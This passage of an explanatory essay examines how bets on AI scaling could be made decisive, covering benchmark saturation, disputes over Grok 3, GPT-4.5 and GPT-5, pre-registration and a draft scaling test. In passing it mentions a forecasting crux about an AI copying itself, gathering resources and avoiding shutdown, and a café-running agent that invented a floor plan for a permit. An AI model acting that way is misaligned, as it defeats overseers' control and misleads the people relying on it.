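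A frozen set must also contain tasks that are far too hard for current models, and these are the most expensive to make. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. By its own analysis, a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described work on longer tasks, which came out a year later. Before then, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" about a month after its release. A question with a 2029 deadline would need tasks that no developer can saturate in three years, and its writer would have to pay people to do them.

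Bettors can also use several measures at once, so that one broken benchmark can't decide the outcome. But the measures may disagree. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of such tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. On METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 could already complete more than half of tasks that long in late 2025. Whether AI can do most three-hour tasks therefore depends on which set of tasks is used. Naam trusts OpenAI's data more, because benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. However, OpenAI's figures come from its own assessment of its staff's work, which outsiders can't repeat.

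Relying on more benchmarks also makes it more likely that at least one will be revised before the deadline. If each of four benchmarks has an independent 30 percent chance of revision, the chance that at least one changes is 76 percent. The bettors then need a rule for combining results that disagree and another for replacing a missing result.

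## Why can both sides claim the same outcome?

Both sides can claim the same outcome because a new model always tests a claim about scaling together with assumptions about the data, the training and the benchmark. People can blame an unwelcome result on whichever assumption they trust least. Both sides have also changed what they mean by "scaling" or "wall" after seeing results. In 2025 Gary Marcus took Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as evidence that scaling had stopped working, while other observers thought Grok 3 and GPT-5 were about as good as the trend predicted.

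### Blaming a side assumption

Suppose a forecaster expects a model with ten times the compute to score 60 percent on a benchmark, and it scores 45. As with a missed loss forecast, the score alone doesn't show whether the scaling law is wrong or the problem lies elsewhere, such as in bad data, a poor training recipe, a fault in the training run or an unfair benchmark.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis has testable consequences only in combination with other beliefs, so after a failed prediction people can keep the hypothesis and give up one of those beliefs instead. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Keeping the hypothesis is sometimes right, as when a flaw in the recipe caused the loss spikes in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. Critics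 can likewise explain away a success by attributing a high score to leaked questions or better data.

Two honest people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same missed forecast. Suppose a proponent is 90 percent sure that the scaling law holds and a critic is 40 percent sure. The run will miss if either the law or a side assumption is false. The last column applies Bayes' rule.

| Person | Sure of the law before the run | Sure of the side assumptions | Sure of the law after a miss |
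| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proponent | 90% | 70% | 73% |
| Critic | 40% | 70% | 17% |
| Proponent | 90% | 95% | 31% |
| Critic | 40% | 95% | 3% |

If both sides have moderate confidence in the side assumptions, the proponent still thinks the law probably holds, while the critic feels vindicated. If both are 95 percent sure of those assumptions, they should conclude that the law probably failed. Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's data and training to be that sure, so arguments about released models tend to resemble the cases in the first two rows.

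### When changing an assumption is legitimate

Sticking with a theory after a failed prediction can be sensible. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They worked out where another planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Gillies uses this case in *The Duhem-Quine Thesis and Underdetermination* to show how hard it can be to know which assumption to change. Mercury's orbit also deviated from Newton's theory, but nobody found another body that could explain the deviation, and Einstein's theory eventually explained it.

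The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the philosopher's way of telling good adjustments from bad ones. Scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by changing the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if these changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures or if the new predictions keep failing. His example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. After it happened in Russia, Marxists devised an explanation.

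Under Lakatos's test, a prediction counts as new only if rival theories and common opinion don't already imply it, so predicting that the next AI model will be better than the last earns almost no credit. The test also can't settle a dispute for good. Copernicus's theory implied small shifts in the stars' positions, which astronomers failed to observe for nearly three centuries and then detected in 1838. A claim about scaling that looks weak today could recover too, but by then its defenders should have predicted something their opponents did not expect.

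### Grok 3 and GPT-4.5

Altman and Marcus had taken opposing public positions before the releases of February 2025, but neither gave a number. Altman wrote in November 2024, "There is no wall." Marcus (2025) quoted this in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, two weeks before GPT-4.5 came out. He repeated his view that adding data and parameters would eventually stop helping and would not fix hallucinations (confident false statements) or "boneheaded errors".

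The investor David Friedberg came closer to naming a test. On the All-In podcast he said that Grok 3 "will resolve this question of whether or not we're hitting a wall". xAI was training the model on about 100,000 chips, several times as many as earlier leading models had used. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks the podcast's forecasts, concludes that Grok 3 did resolve the question and that scaling still worked. It cites analysts who found that Grok 3 improved on Grok 2 by roughly as much as scaling curves predict for ten times the compute, and Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, who thought the model performed as people had expected.

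Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same model, that "pure scaling has not worked". Grok 3 had given him a confident account of a significant earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

Both accounts can be true. Benchmark scores can rise as the curves predict while a model keeps making silly mistakes, and scaling laws don't predict how many it will make. Marcus deserves some credit for predicting that the mistakes would persist, but his being right would be evidence against scaling only if proponents had promised that the mistakes would disappear at that amount of compute. The proponents' claim is no stronger, because All-In Predictions gives no score that anyone had forecast for Grok 3. Friedberg named the model that would settle the question but didn't specify what result it would need to achieve.

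GPT-4.5 followed at the end of the month. Fortune (2025) reported no clear, across-the-board leap in performance. Marcus wrote in *Hot take* that he had predicted a "nothing burger" and was right. He also noted that one respected forecaster had moved his AGI forecast to a later date, a rare case of someone changing a stated forecast because of a release.

In the same post Marcus claimed to have been right that pure scaling would hit a wall, "or at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns". The second half is much weaker than the first, because scaling laws themselves predict diminishing returns. These would count against a law only if returns diminished faster than the fitted curve predicts. The post *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* records that Marcus had been saying since April 2024 that returns were diminishing. He was early, but a believer in scaling laws could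 have said the same. Mind Matters' *Hype despite ongoing failure to build human-like AI = "scandal"* quotes him a little later defining the wall as "a point of diminishing results", and under that definition the two claims are the same.

Proponents could also blame an assumption, namely that comparing GPT-4.5 with other models isolates the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5 could not reason step by step, whereas Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, could either answer quickly or reason at length first, so comparing the two mixes the effects of pretraining and post-training. This excuse passes Lakatos's first requirement because it leads to a new prediction. If a developer gives a much larger pretrained model the same reasoning training as a smaller one, the larger model should be clearly better, which someone who thinks pretraining is exhausted wouldn't expect.

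### GPT-5

In *A Bear Case*, the LessWrong writer Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would be a small improvement and that OpenAI would not give the name to a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Ruthenis expected the name to go instead to a "Frankenstein's monster" made from OpenAI's existing products. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this was close to the truth, since GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's performance, good or bad, therefore could not have shown what a hundredfold increase in compute does.

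People argued as though GPT-5 could settle whether scaling continues. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found it marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, and noted that more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, said the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

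In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) replied that GPT-5 was a small step from OpenAI's o3 but a very large one from the original GPT-4. OpenAI released only one notable model, GPT-3.5, between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so each of the later steps looked small. Mowshowitz also quotes the commentator Prinz, who pointed out that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5" four months earlier, or given the name to its olympiad model a few months later. The AI safety commentator Rob Miles thought GPT-5's release was "not much of an update" because it matched the projected trend.

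METR had published that trend in task length in March 2025, five months before GPT-5's release, so the claim that GPT-5 was on trend could have turned out false. Marcus had just as clearly predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users were disappointed. His prediction was mainly about the gap between the model and what OpenAI had led people to expect, while Miles's was about whether the model fit METR's trend. We can learn little about returns to compute from either prediction, especially since Epoch AI credits much of GPT-5's improvement to post-training.

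### What counts as scaling

This raises the question of whether gains from post-training count as a success for scaling. Programmers became far more impressed with coding agents at the end of 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin says that, as far as he can tell, developers had made no progress on the obstacles sceptics had named, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. The best explanation he knows of is that "yet again scaling and reinforcement learning worked".

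Marcus (2026) argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules and programs. Marcus counts 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in Claude Code and calls its success "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs" (large language models).

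| Source of improvement | How proponents count it | How critics count it | On record beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger pretraining runs | Scaling | Scaling | Scaling laws, since 2020 |
| More compute for reinforcement learning and inference | Scaling | A substitute for pretraining that had stalled | Nadella and Marcus both described inference as the next thing to scale by February 2025 |
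| Tools and harness | Ways of using a better model | Classical AI making up for what neural networks lack | Marcus had long argued for hybrid systems |

Marcus says his 2022 essay also called for symbolic tools. He held that view long before coding agents existed, so he can fairly claim the last row. But he never said how much symbolic code a system needs, and a language model that runs its own programs satisfies a very loose version of his idea. Someone who thought he was calling for a different kind of AI could reasonably feel he had accepted less than he had asked for.

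The timing also suggests that tools were only part of the cause. Claude Code was available by early March 2025, when *A Bear Case* listed it among recent releases, but it won programmers over only after Anthropic put a better model into it in November. *November Inflection* (2026) credits the combination of model and tool. Anthropic also kept changing the harness, so the timing doesn't cleanly separate the two effects. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 allow a better comparison because the model stayed the same. Switching the harness raised its score by 37 points, which shows that software can matter as much as critics claim.

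Some gains don't come from tools. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture about the unit distance problem. According to Wiblin, it was a general language model that used no mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Marcus's explanation of Claude Code doesn't cover this case, though a critic could still attribute the result to reinforcement learning.

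Claude Mythos may be the test that GPT-4.5's defenders needed. Wiblin reports rumours that it has about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and that Anthropic trained it from scratch. On Anthropic's own index of abilities, it brought about six months' progress in three. Its successor, two months later, returned to the old trend. Wiblin therefore expects a similar jump whenever a company trains a new largest model, with ordinary progress in between. Nobody who thinks pretraining is finished would predict that, so his prediction counts as novel in Lakatos's sense. The jump favours proponents if the rumours about size are right. The return to the old pace looks doubtful, because METR's October assessment, which included unreleased Anthropic models, found that progress had stayed fast.

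Before GPT-5 came out, Marcus wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that "scaling has run out (like I said it would)". If he meant pretraining, the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 also count against this earlier claim.

He made a more useful prediction in February 2025, when he argued that extra reasoning time would help mainly in mathematics and coding, because developers can generate large amounts of verified data there. *A Bear Case* made much the same prediction two weeks later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* reports that reasoning models improved greatly at mathematics, logic and coding that year but could not carry this over to booking a flight or organising an event. A senior employee of an AI company said this had lengthened his timeline to AGI, because he had hoped the skill would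 spread.

Proponents' shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference produced an olympiad gold medal sooner than most forecasters expected, and then original mathematics. By Lakatos's standard the shift was progressive, but it also widened the claim that scaling continues. If "scaling" includes pretraining, post-training, inference, data and tools, strong progress in any of them can hide a stall in another, and only a general halt would refute the claim. Critics have instead narrowed the term to "pure scaling", which no leading company still does, so nothing a company achieves can count against their claim that pure scaling has failed.

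### No wall and no general intelligence

Ruthenis avoids this argument by granting proponents almost everything. In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, Ruthenis called AI's rapid progress "indisputable" but was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". On this view, models keep getting better at the things they already improve at for as long as developers can add compute, data and better methods. Benchmark scores rise at the same rate, but general intelligence doesn't arrive, because the models accumulate skills but lack the ability to deal with whatever comes up.

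Ruthenis compares language models to Cyc, a project that tried to build AI by having people enter human knowledge as logical statements. Cyc grew to 30 million statements at a cost of $200 million. The number doubled about every six years, a rate that would bring it to 100 million, the supposed level of a typical person's knowledge, in 2032. This smooth exponential growth lasted for decades without leading to general intelligence. Ruthenis thinks a large enough language model could imitate general intelligence well enough to be dangerous, but expects compute to run short first, and gives language models about a 20 percent chance of becoming transformative or catastrophic.

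Most of the tests that people propose can't distinguish this view from a proponent's, because both predict the same result.

| Test | Proponents expect | Ruthenis's view implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of a larger run | It matches the scaling law | The same |
| Score on a published benchmark | It keeps rising | The same |
| METR's time horizon | It keeps lengthening | The same, while compute lasts |
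| Unfamiliar environments, without special training | Steady improvement | Little improvement |
| Messy work that nobody can mark automatically | The gap with checkable work narrows | The gap stays or widens |

Even the last two rows do not test the strongest form of the claim. Ruthenis imagines language models automating AI research and producing a system that wipes out humanity, and says it would still not be an AGI, because its inner workings would not be those of a general intelligence. Nothing a model does could refute that, because it is a claim about how the model works inside. Ruthenis accepts that policy should be largely the same either way.

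*A Bear Case* made predictions that are easier to test. It forecast that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" and that models would fail outside the tasks they had trained on. In the comments, one reader suggested letting AI play new games against average people, take jobs on freelancing sites or enrol in online universities. Another, who was working on METR's time-horizon paper, replied that good measurements of this kind could show whether generalisation was improving or levelling off.

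ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzles, is close to the first suggestion. Its best score rose steeply during 2026, even on the harness shared by every company. That rise counts against the forecast unless developers trained on very similar puzzles, which outsiders can't check.

Evidence from messy work is less favourable to AI. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a real café in Stockholm. Wiblin reported in July that the café had hired two baristas and sold about $10,000 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The agent invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them. On Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, models' results rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, while the test's creators think a good human player could make over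 $60,000. AI is clearly improving at messy work, but Wiblin knows of no evaluation that shows whether its performance there is catching up with its performance on clean tasks.

The gold medals at the 2025 olympiad had already divided people who agreed about the facts. Ruthenis grew more confident that summer that language models won't reach AGI. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same post, thought the medals meant that nobody could any longer rule out AGI from models of roughly the current size, though those models still couldn't keep learning after training. Wiblin has said he would change his mind if AI-run shops made a profit and competed with human managers. Profits from a business unlike anything the model had trained on would also count strongly against Ruthenis's forecast. If several more generations of models set benchmark records but still lost money running businesses, proponents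 would have to explain why the models' skill on benchmarks had not carried over.

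## How could a test be written that both sides would have to accept?

Proponents and critics would have to write the test together. Before the training run, each side would publish a probability for every possible result and sign a statement of what it will say about each one. A neutral party would then score the results. The well-known bets on AI scaling all lack at least one of these features. Similar arrangements in other fields suggest that opponents can settle a narrow question this way but rarely change their broader views.

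### Lessons from pre-registration

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) make the case for pre-registration in natural language processing in *Preregistering NLP research*. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before starting different kinds of study, and favoured registered reports, which a journal reviews before the researchers run any experiments. Bell and Kampman explain that reviewers of these reports judge only the question and the methods, so the journal publishes a negative result as readily as a positive one. Criticism before the experiments also becomes more valuable as computing costs rise.

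Developers adjust their methods as they work, which makes a rigid plan hard to follow. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits registration into two stages. Before training, researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare their model with. After finishing the model but before testing it, they describe it, say whether they have already seen the test data, and list every change to the original plan.

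Registering the measure of success matters because different measures can give opposite impressions of the same work. Hofman and colleagues describe a model that predicts how widely people will share a social media post. Its accuracy was close to 100 percent at predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, because very few posts do, but it explained only about 35 percent of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing these results could report only the better one.

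Hofman's team tried the form on six doctoral students. When asked what they would do if their model scored worse than expected on the test, three described steps that reused the test data, although they had just registered their plans. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that someone other than the developer should hold the test.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the objections to preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Researchers can explore the data first and register only the hypothesis that already looks right. Registering a prediction may also make them more determined to defend it. A public plan may deter rivals who had the same idea, or give the idea to a laboratory with more resources.

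One of their objections is that a researcher needs only one setting in which a method works to show that it works, but would have to try every setting to show that it doesn't. A critic who says that scaling has hit a wall has the same problem, because a failed run leaves every other recipe untested. A fair test therefore can't require critics to prove that no recipe would work, but it can have both sides predict the result of one specified run.

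Søgaard and colleagues would require pre-registration only where mistakes have serious consequences. They suggest that very large pretraining runs might qualify, since few people could repeat one to check the result.

### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). Most said the work was harder than on an ordinary project but the results were better, and 27 said they would do it again.

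Far fewer, about 34 percent, reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, while 24 percent reported no shift and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent more, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues know of no such project in which one side openly admitted complete defeat. All 29 scholars came from projects that had been published or were close to it, so the results across all such projects are probably worse.

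The participants recommended a written agreement, almost like a contract, and an arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Isch and colleagues suspect that people who privately doubt their own theory avoid these projects, and suggest recruiting less prominent supporters instead.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100. The worried group's median probability fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't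 the main reason they disagreed.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events they could observe by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in ability, the usual subjects of bets about AI, were weak cruxes. The participants disagreed about catastrophe rather than scaling, but the result suggests that the next benchmark may not settle a much larger disagreement.

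*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, suggests one reason why a question may not reduce disagreement. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may take a yes to mean an alarming event, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that meets the criteria only on a technicality. The two sides therefore need to agree on what an answer would mean as well as on how to reach it.

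Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. This complicates the advice to recruit less prominent people, who may be easier to sign up but whose concessions would persuade fewer others.

A similar search took place in July 2025, at a workshop attended by people from the opposing camps behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology". "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

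The two camps' joint statement includes no observation that would decide between them. Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the leading companies' reports, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore favour neither camp. Both camps also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

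Both camps expected that AI would not yet be discovering new science on its own in early 2029. If OpenAI's mathematical results hold up, and if mathematics counts as science, both were wrong. *AI 2027* had agreed to this part of the statement "only barely", so an early discovery would count slightly in its favour.

The two camps said they were working on measures that could distinguish between the futures they predict. Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined a larger group whose paper, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing AI outside fixed benchmarks.

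### What a question is worth before it resolves

Anyone can calculate how much a question would teach them before knowing the answer. The calculation needs the probability that each side gives to a yes. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the result = odds before × (proponents' probability of the result / critics' probability of the result)

Suppose a reader thinks proponents and critics are equally likely to be right. Proponents put the probability of a yes at 80 percent, and critics put it at 30 percent. After a yes, the reader should be 80 / (80 + 30), or 73 percent, confident that the proponents are right. After a no, the reader should be 20 / (20 + 70), or 22 percent, confident. If proponents had said 60 percent and critics 50 percent, the reader would be 55 percent confident after a yes and 44 percent after a no, so either result would barely change the reader's view.

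The reader can also work out how far to expect their confidence to move, averaged over both answers. If w is their initial confidence in the proponents, and p and c are the two sides' probabilities of a yes, then

expected movement = 2w(1 − w) × |p − c|

For a reader at 50 percent, this is half the gap between the two probabilities.

| Proponents' chance of yes | Critics' chance of yes | Reader after a yes | Reader after a no | Expected movement |
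| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% | 25 points |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% | 5 points |
| 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% | 5 points |
| 3% | 1% | 75% | 49% | 1 point |

The third row shows a problem that can arise with unequal odds. One person who thinks an event has a 95 percent chance and another who thinks it has an 85 percent chance can both expect to profit from opposite sides of a bet at 10 to 1, the odds that Miles Brundage gave Gary Marcus, because the break-even point is 91 percent. Since they nearly agree, a reader learns almost nothing if the event happens. Bettors should publish their probabilities as well as the odds.

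The last row shows the problem with a very high threshold, such as AI doing every job by next year. A yes would be good evidence for the proponents, but there is only about a 2 percent chance of one. A no is nearly certain, so it would hardly change the reader's view.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures. Value of information is how much the answer to a question is expected to change one person's belief. Value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to change the gap between two people's beliefs, which some questions would widen. The institute has published its code and the participants' forecasts in *adversarial-collab*, so others can test their own questions in the same way.

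People may not state their true probabilities, however. A proponent who believes 80 percent might say 60 to limit the embarrassment of being wrong. A penalty equal to the squared error discourages this, because an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. This proponent would expect a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16, for saying 80, compared with 0.20 for saying 60.

Outsiders could supply a third set of probabilities. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that such systems did much worse on conditional questions, and both AI and human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Both weaknesses would affect forecasts for a scaling test, because forecasters would have to predict what a model would score if somebody trained it.

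### An illustrative test

The illustrative test below uses invented numbers. It concerns the ability claim, because many critics already accept that loss will keep falling. Each section sets out terms that bets and registered forecasts usually leave out. A model scores 30 percent on a set of unfamiliar tasks, and the two sides predict the score of a larger model trained with ten times the compute.

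| Term | First draft |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | With the same recipe, ten times the training compute raises scores on unfamiliar tasks as much as the trend among smaller models implies |
| Compute increment | From 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Recipe | The developer deposits the data mixture, model design and training rules with the resolver and does not change them |
| Test set | 100 new private tasks, one attempt each |
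| Proponents' prediction | 47%, give or take 7 points |
| Critics' prediction | 31%, give or take 6 points |
| Dates | Recipe frozen by 1 March 2027, result by 31 December 2027 |
| Resolver | A panel of three, with one member from each side and a third whom both choose |
| Void if | Nobody trains the model, the recipe changes, or the developer does not disclose the compute |
| Afterwards | Each side says publicly whether its prediction was right |

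The proponents' figure comes from the formula Apple's researchers tested, with an exponent of 0.2. The tolerance applies in both directions, so a score of 60 percent would also count as a miss.

### Attacks on the draft and repairs

Proponents would object that a low score might come from a botched training run, which would weaken it as evidence against them. Suppose that one run in five goes wrong and that a faulty model always scores low. The proponents' predicted chance of success then falls from 80 to 64 percent, and the critics' from 30 to 24 percent. After a low score, a neutral reader would be 32 percent confident in the proponents instead of 22 percent.

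A second forecast, of held-out loss, would fix this. In the worked example, where the scaling law has a floor of 1.80, ten times the compute lowers the loss from 2.400 to 2.277. The panel would open the private tasks only if the loss came within 1 percent of 2.277, the accuracy Marin has achieved in its registered runs. The panel would decide before anyone knew the score, so neither side could use the check to escape a bad result.

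Critics would reply that a high loss may itself show that scaling has reached a limit, so proponents would be discarding the most important evidence if they voided the test. A loss above 2.300 should therefore not void it. Both sides would instead announce that the loss forecast had failed for this recipe at this scale and that the ability claim remained untested. If an outside engineer found a specific fault, the developer could fix it once, but would have to make the same change to the smaller model and retest it.

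Critics would then object that the developer could train on similar tasks. The evaluators should therefore reveal the kinds of task only after the developer has deposited the recipe, and should run both models on their own machines so that no task reaches the developer. They could write 800 tasks and split them randomly into two halves. They would use one half to measure the smaller model before the two sides make their predictions, and keep the other for the final test.

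Using 400 tasks in the final test instead of 100 also reduces the effect of luck. With 100 tasks, a model whose true score was 47 percent would score below 40 percent about 7 percent of the time. With 400, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

Several other loose terms would let one side reinterpret the result:

- **Post-training.** Compute covers pretraining and post-training together, and both models divide it in the same proportion.
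- **Inference.** Both models get the same harness and the same limit on the tokens they may use per task.
- **Tuning.** The developer lists the settings it may still adjust and a range for each, as Bell and Kampman suggest, so that nobody can blame an unregistered setting later.
- **Repeated runs.** The developer registers every run of this size before it starts, and only the first one counts. Otherwise it could train three models and submit the best.

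The rules for voiding the test need the most work. Under the first draft, a developer that disliked the early results could void the test by stopping the run or withholding the compute figure. A better rule voids the test only if the developer withdraws before training starts. If the developer withdraws later, the panel publishes the reason and the loss so far, and proponents agree not to cite the model as evidence for their claim.

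The two predictions also don't cover every possible score. If the exponent halved, the larger model would score about 38 percent, which lies between the two ranges. Each side should therefore give a probability for every possible score and sign the matching statement in advance.

| Score | Proponents' probability | Critics' probability | Neutral reader's confidence in proponents afterwards | Statement that both sides sign |
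| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 25% | 2% | 5% | 29% | The larger model did worse, which neither side expected |
| 25–37% | 8% | 50% | 14% | The critics were right that extra compute would bring little gain on these tasks |
| Between 37% and 40% | 5% | 10% | 33% | The gain fell between the two predictions |
| 40–54% | 80% | 30% | 73% | The proponents were right about the gain from extra compute on these tasks |
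| Above 54% | 5% | 5% | 50% | The gain was larger than either side predicted |

The statements are deliberately narrow. A critic can sign them and still believe that language models will never become general intelligence, and a proponent whose prediction fails can still expect a better recipe to succeed. Even a clear win for the proponents would raise a neutral reader's confidence in their view only to 73 percent. Three wins in a row would raise it to 95 percent, but only if the tests were independent, and three runs by the same developer with the same recipe would not be.

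A critic may still say that the chosen tasks are not unfamiliar enough, or a proponent may say that they are too strange to matter. The best protection is to have each side write half of the tasks and veto a limited number of the other side's before anyone sees a score. The panel can also publish scores under several reasonable harnesses if the agreement specifies which harness's score counts.

### Who could run it

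Open laboratories already work in the right way but lack the compute. The larger model in the illustration would need about 40 times as much compute as the 535-billion-parameter model that Marin finished in November 2026. Marin could run the same test with far smaller models, but both sides would probably make similar predictions at that scale, so a neutral reader would learn little from the result. A small run would still be a useful rehearsal, because it would expose faulty rules before anyone spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a large one.

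Leading companies have the compute but want to keep their plans secret. A sealed prediction partly solves this problem. The company writes down its forecast and planned compute, then registers the document without publishing it. Hofman and colleagues note that existing registration sites time-stamp a plan and let its author keep it private until they choose to release it.

A company that trusts no outside site could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Anyone who later sees the document can recalculate the code to confirm that the text has not changed. The company should add a long random string to the document before calculating the code, because otherwise a rival could calculate the codes for every plausible loss from 2.000 to 2.999 and see which one matched.

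Sealing a forecast shows when the company wrote it, but not how many others it wrote. If a company sealed five independent forecasts, each with a 30 percent chance of being right, it would have an 83 percent chance of having at least one success to reveal. An outside body should therefore hold all the forecasts, publish how many it has, and open every one on a fixed date, whether or not the company releases the model.

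Outsiders would still need to check the compute and the score. Anthropic has already let METR assess unreleased models, though with heavy redactions. A contract for a scaling test could limit publication to the compute, the loss and the score, and forbid the company from withholding any of them after the run. *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" both call for independent auditors to evaluate leading systems during and after training. Both propose this for safety, but auditors with that access could also check these numbers.

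Companies have little reason to volunteer. Success would confirm what investors already hope, and failure could be expensive. Small rewards have worked elsewhere. Bell and Kampman report that the share of papers with public data rose from 3 to 39 percent at one journal after it began awarding badges for open practices. But a badge is unlikely to persuade a company to risk its next funding round. A sealed loss forecast is a more realistic start, because a company that already runs pilots could produce one at almost no extra cost. The private tasks are harder to arrange, since outside evaluators would have to write and pay for them before knowing whether any company would take part.
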